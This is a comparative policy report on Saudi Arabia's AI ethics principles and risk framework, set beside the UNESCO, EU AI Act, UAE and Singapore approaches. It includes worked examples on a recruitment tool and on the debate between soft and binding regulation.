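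Under the 2023 categories, the assistant fits best as limited risk. It is hard to call high-risk because it makes no decisions about anyone's rights. The agency could argue for "little or no risk" because of the human review and the harmless data, but an error in a meeting summary is more likely to mislead officials than a misfiled spam message. Eight medium scores would also be hard to reconcile with that category. The choice determines whether SDAIA applies the Principles to the assistant or only recommends them.

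Gowling WLG describes no rule for converting scores into categories. A category depends largely on what a system is for, while a score depends on what might go wrong and how often. A city that piloted social scoring on a few hundred residents might rate the risk of unfair treatment as "likely" with high impact, score it 9, and add safeguards, but the Principles would still prohibit the pilot. Organisations should therefore determine the category first and score individual risks only if the system is allowed.

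They should also recheck the category when the use changes. If the agency let its assistant summarise citizens' appeals against refused benefits, the assistant would be handling sensitive data, and a bad summary could deprive someone of income. The agency should include such a change among the reassessment triggers that the Framework's first phase requires it to define.

### The prospect of a binding AI law

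The government has not announced any legislative process for an AI-specific law, according to CMS. It published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 but has not enacted it. Despite its name, the draft concerns "data embassies", in which foreign entities could host data in the Kingdom under their own law.

The draft Responsible AI Policy, on which SDAIA consulted from 3 April to 3 May 2026, comes closer to AI regulation. It would introduce a third scale:

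| Document | What it classifies | Levels | Consequence of the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Principles (2023) | A whole system | Little or no, limited, high, unacceptable | Not permitted |
| The 2026 Framework | A single risk | Low, medium, high, catastrophic | The organisation chooses a treatment |
| Draft Responsible AI Policy (2026) | A whole system | Minimal or negligible, limited, high, critical | Release prohibited |

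"High" would thus have three meanings, and a company could truthfully report that its high-risk system has no high risks.

The draft would settle several matters that the Principles leave open. SDAIA would publish a register classifying systems by risk, so developers would no longer rely only on their own judgement. Nobody could release a high-risk system until SDAIA had accredited its safety reports and technical test results. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*, SDAIA could also suspend critical or high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against providers that do not comply. Access Partnership also lists audits for high-risk systems and ethics labels tied to levels of compliance. Companies would have to renew their registration every year.

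Some of the design duties look too broad. Developers would have to embed tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert. That is sensible for a generated photograph but hard to apply to a credit score or to a memo that an official has rewritten.

Article 4(1) of Resolution 292 gives SDAIA no power to stop a system, so SDAIA may need a firmer legal basis to issue suspension orders that would survive a challenge.

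The *Responsible AI Policy* was still a proposal in September 2026. The OECD's entry on it already lists early results from the policy, including greater awareness of AI governance, but these can hardly have come from duties that were not yet in force. According to the entry, supporting regulations, standards and compliance mechanisms are expected to follow, so much of the detail would still have to be written after the policy was adopted.

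### The Principles at the Riyadh forum

SDAIA had a large audience for its approach when Riyadh hosted the fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from 14 to 17 September 2026. About 16,500 people registered, and some 60 ministers and heads of delegation attended a closed session on the first day. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, urged countries to act on their shared principles, according to *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum* (Hassan, 2026).

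At a press briefing the day before, SDAIA's president had said that the seven principles must apply to an AI system from design and development through use. He warned against handing important decisions to AI without adequate oversight, and said the aim was to keep a human role without slowing innovation. He also listed the risk framework among the year's initiatives. SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, Abdulrahman al-Habib, counted the framework among more than 12 tools for regulating AI, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Al-Habib argued that people are more dangerous than AI because they build it and decide how to use it.

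Officials thus presented the Principles as the base of a growing set of instruments, which fits their place in the 2026 Framework. The same newspaper's report of the president's briefing was less exact. It listed the seven principles as fairness, data privacy, information security, humanity, environment and society, respect for customs and beliefs, and responsibility. This list counts privacy and security as separate principles, and likewise humanity and respect for customs, so it reaches seven while omitting both "reliability and safety" and "transparency and explainability".

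## How the Saudi rules compare with other frameworks

SDAIA writes in the introduction to the Principles that it drew on international practices and standards, but does not name them there. The wording on risk and prohibited uses suggests they included UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore are closer comparisons on legal force, because both also rely on voluntary guidance.

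### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It calls for "final human determination" of decisions that are irreversible, are hard to reverse or may involve life and death. It adds that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". SDAIA's control on human oversight covers the same subjects in the same order and uses the same soft "should not". SDAIA almost certainly adapted the passage, which would explain why a control about oversight ends with a sentence on social scoring.

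SDAIA's version is weaker than UNESCO's in some respects. It requires human oversight, whereas UNESCO recommends that a human make the final decision, so a doctor who merely supervised an automated triage system might satisfy SDAIA but not UNESCO. It also leaves out decisions that are hard but not impossible to reverse, so a dismissal that a court could undo two years later fits UNESCO's wording better. UNESCO's members also agreed that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and the Saudi control has no equivalent. On the other hand, SDAIA writes that oversight "must" exist, where UNESCO uses "should", and it lists social classification as a use it does not permit.

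The UNESCO and SDAIA texts both start from human rights. UNESCO adds the environment, diversity and peaceful societies, and SDAIA adds the Kingdom's cultural and social values. UNESCO's members agreed that respect for diversity must be consistent with international human rights law, which gives a developer some guidance if a local custom conflicts with a right. SDAIA lists both rights and cultural values but doesn't rank them.

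UNESCO's Recommendation is not binding and has no risk categories. It mainly addresses governments, so SDAIA's numbered controls and named roles are more useful to a developer. But UNESCO's members agreed that governments should adopt a regulatory framework with a procedure for ethical impact assessments, particularly for public authorities. SDAIA lists such an assessment only as an optional tool.

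### The EU's four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. It describes the top level as a clear threat to people's "safety, livelihoods and rights", and SDAIA names the same three things in the same order. SDAIA published the Principles before the EU adopted the Act in 2024, so SDAIA must have worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal or material about it.

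That proposal banned harmful manipulation of behaviour, exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities, and police use of live facial recognition and similar technology in public places. SDAIA's examples of unacceptable risk match all of these except the last, which is the ban that would have restricted the state's security services most directly.

The categories differ more at the limited level. In the EU, the main duty at this level is transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. SDAIA applies all seven principles to limited-risk systems, so on paper a Saudi chatbot developer has more to do than a European one. The Saudi scope is also wider, because the EU exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes and SDAIA does not.

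### What the AI Act adds

EU lawmakers specified which uses of AI count as "high risk" rather than leaving developers to decide. The Commission's examples include AI used in scoring exams, sorting CVs, refusing loans and robot-assisted surgery. A provider can argue from the wording of the law that its system falls outside a listed use.

The Act now prohibits nine practices, and the newest ban shows how much detail a workable ban may need. From 2 December 2026, it covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a provider breaks the rule by selling a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish depictions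 and allows certain medical uses. SDAIA's phrase "exploitation of children" would surely cover an app designed to make abuse images, but it is unclear whether it covers a general image generator that users can trick into making them.

Some of the EU's bans have exceptions. Police may use live biometric identification to find missing people, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate suspects in serious crimes, subject to authorisation and other safeguards. SDAIA's statement on mass surveillance has no exceptions, so it looks stricter, but it gives security agencies no guidance on urgent cases.

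For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act sets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Before selling a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets them. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers assess their own systems. Among those uses, the official codes for appointing outside assessors cover only biometric systems. Saudi providers may also assess their own systems, but European providers must do so against written requirements, and a public authority can demand the documentation and take the product off the market.

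Under the EU AI Act, fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?* gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% for high-risk employment systems. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones.

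### Which EU duties apply in late 2026

Many of these duties are not yet in force. The 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, and most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
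| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Even after 2027, systems already on the market will be exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

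As of December 2026, European providers do not yet have to carry out the high-risk assessments, because the EU waited for the standards. SDAIA has called for assessments of high-risk systems since 2023, but it announced them without publishing a procedure.

### The UAE and the other Gulf states

The UAE AI and Blockchain Council published its guidelines, *AI Ethics* (2022), nine months before the final Saudi text. They contain eight non-binding principles, most of which overlap with SDAIA's seven. They give more attention to energy, advising developers to estimate a model's electricity use and carbon emissions and to consider smaller models.

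The UAE's guidelines sort decisions by their impact rather than systems by risk, and take no account of how likely the harm is. They apply only to systems that make or inform "significant decisions", such as making an employee redundant. Stricter recommendations cover "critical decisions", such as a criminal verdict that could lead to a life sentence. Under these, an outside auditor should examine the system, and operators should consider publishing the results if the public has an interest in them.

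The UAE also counts decisions as significant if each is trivial but together they affect society, for example when a popular website chooses what to show its users. The Saudi categories leave a gap here, because the website's owner could look at a single recommendation and conclude that the risk was limited.

The UAE's guidelines are inconsistent on life-and-death decisions. In one place they advise that a human operator should verify such decisions, and in another that nobody should delegate them to AI. They also advise developers to make systems follow the norms of the community the systems serve. Unlike SDAIA, they suggest a method, which is to identify the norms relevant to the system's task, document them and measure whether the system conforms.

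Later UAE measures include both binding and voluntary ones. In September 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial zone with its own laws, added binding rules on processing personal data with autonomous systems. In 2024 the federal government issued a non-binding AI charter of 12 principles.

*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) found the same preference for guidance across the Gulf. It analysed the AI strategies of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait, together with related laws and policies up to January 2025, and called their common approach "soft regulation". None of the six had a comprehensive AI law. All had joined UNESCO's Recommendation, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. In 2024 the region produced four new AI strategies and guidelines but only one new AI-related legal provision.

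The paper ranks Saudi Arabia and the UAE ahead of their neighbours in involving companies and universities, and finds that civil society has little say anywhere in the region.

### Singapore's two dimensions of harm

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, which two government agencies published in 2019 and revised in 2020, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations weigh the probability and severity of harm, the two factors that SDAIA multiplies in its 2026 Framework. Singapore uses them more narrowly, to determine how closely a person should be involved in a decision. A person may make each decision with the system's advice, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or leave it to run alone.

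Singapore's matrix rates the likelihood and severity of harm as "high" or "low", without numbers. It is cruder than SDAIA's 16-cell matrix, but it separates rare catastrophes from near-certain nuisances, which can get the same score under the Saudi method. A hospital using it could require human control where an error would be rare but deadly, and let appointment reminders run unattended. Singapore's framework also recommends considering whether harm is reversible and whether people can seek redress.

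The Saudi method is better for keeping a register of many risks, because staff can rank the scores and track them over time. Singapore's matrix leads more directly to a design decision. An organisation could sensibly use both.

Singapore has since added AI Verify, a testing toolkit that sets no pass mark. It issued guidance on generative AI in 2024 and a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The agent framework advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before deployment, considering what data it can reach and whether its actions are reversible, and to limit its access accordingly. One of the fairness tools SDAIA recommends, Veritas, comes from a project led by Singapore's central bank.

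The five frameworks compare as follows. The last column leaves out penalties under other laws, such as those on personal data.

| Framework | Values invoked | Sorting by risk | Prohibited uses | Who checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Human rights, Saudi cultural and social values | Four categories, plus scores for single risks | Three examples, undefined | Mainly the organisation | None |
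| UNESCO | Human rights, environment, diversity, peace | No categories | Social scoring and mass surveillance, as a recommendation | Member states | None |
| EU | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Four levels, with listed high-risk uses | Nine defined practices | The provider or an outside assessor, supervised by public authorities | Fines |
| UAE | Human values, community norms, sustainability | Significant and critical decisions | No list | The organisation, with outside audits for critical decisions | None |
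| Singapore | Fair, explainable, transparent and human-centred AI | Probability and severity of harm | No list | The organisation, with optional testing | None |

### The CV-screening tool under each framework

The retailer in Jeddah had to work out whether its tool for ranking job applicants was limited-risk or high-risk under the Saudi rules. In the EU, it would clearly be high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its output is a primary input to their decision. A tool that only organised the CVs into a searchable database would be exempt.

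From December 2027, the European vendor of a new ranking tool would have to complete the assessment, document the system and register it. The employer would have to tell applicants about the tool and assign competent people to oversee it. A rejected applicant could in many cases demand an explanation from the employer.

Tests for bias often need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The EU's 2026 amendment lets both vendors and employers process such data for this purpose where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

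The EU AI Act could also apply to Saudi vendors, because it covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A Riyadh company with customers in Paris would need the full European documentation and could reuse much of it in Saudi Arabia.

In the UAE, a decision not to interview someone would probably count as significant, because a decision to dismiss someone does. *AI Ethics* discusses a similar tool. The tool's developer trained it on the records of existing employees, most of them from one ethnic background, and it learned to filter applicants by name and nationality. The guidelines recommend testing for this and either balancing the training data or using only relevant fields. The employer should also tell applicants about the tool's role and let them challenge the result. An outside audit would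 be needed only if the decision was critical, and a decision about a job in a shop probably is not.

In Singapore, the retailer would first assess how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Losing a chance of work is fairly serious, and a biased tool would cause that harm often, so a recruiter should make the decision and use the ranking only as advice. This would help little if the recruiter had 2,000 applications and read only the top hundred.

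None of these frameworks sets a numerical limit on the gap between groups. The tool that shortlisted 6% of men and 4% of women would not automatically pass or fail under any of them, although an authority in the EU could question the vendor's judgement.

### Soft or binding rules

The arguments for Saudi Arabia's soft regulation are speed and cost. Albous and colleagues write that soft regulation encourages rapid innovation and lets governments adapt their rules to local conditions. SDAIA can revise its guidance without new legislation, which is useful because the field changes every few months. Binding rules also cost money to follow, and Mills reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk uses. A vendor with hundreds of customers would easily absorb this cost, but a start-up with five employees might drop the product.

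Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes to the Act mostly cosmetic and says they only gave the EU more time. A country that copied the Act in 2024 would have taken on duties that the EU itself was not ready to apply.

The opposite view is that risk categories protect people very little without procedures or penalties. An applicant wrongly rejected by a Saudi company's AI tool has no remedy under the Principles. Voluntary rules can also put careful vendors at a disadvantage, because they pay for proper testing that competitors can skip. Albous and colleagues warn of "ethicswashing", or lofty ethical declarations with little enforcement, and recommend stronger legal mechanisms.

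Neither side has good evidence on outcomes. The EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply, and the Gulf study analysed documents without measuring long-term effects, so it cannot show whether soft rules produced more innovation or left more people unprotected.

The European delay is also a weaker argument for soft rules than it first appears, because it concerned requirements that depend on technical standards, such as how to test data or document a model. The first eight prohibitions needed no such standards and took effect on schedule in February 2025. Guidance therefore makes much more sense for technical judgements, where a regulator that fixes the details too early may get them wrong, than for social scoring or the exploitation of children. Few legitimate companies want to build systems for those purposes, so penalties would do the Saudi AI industry little harm. SDAIA would first have to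 define the prohibited uses, because it would be unfair to fine developers for breaching undefined terms.
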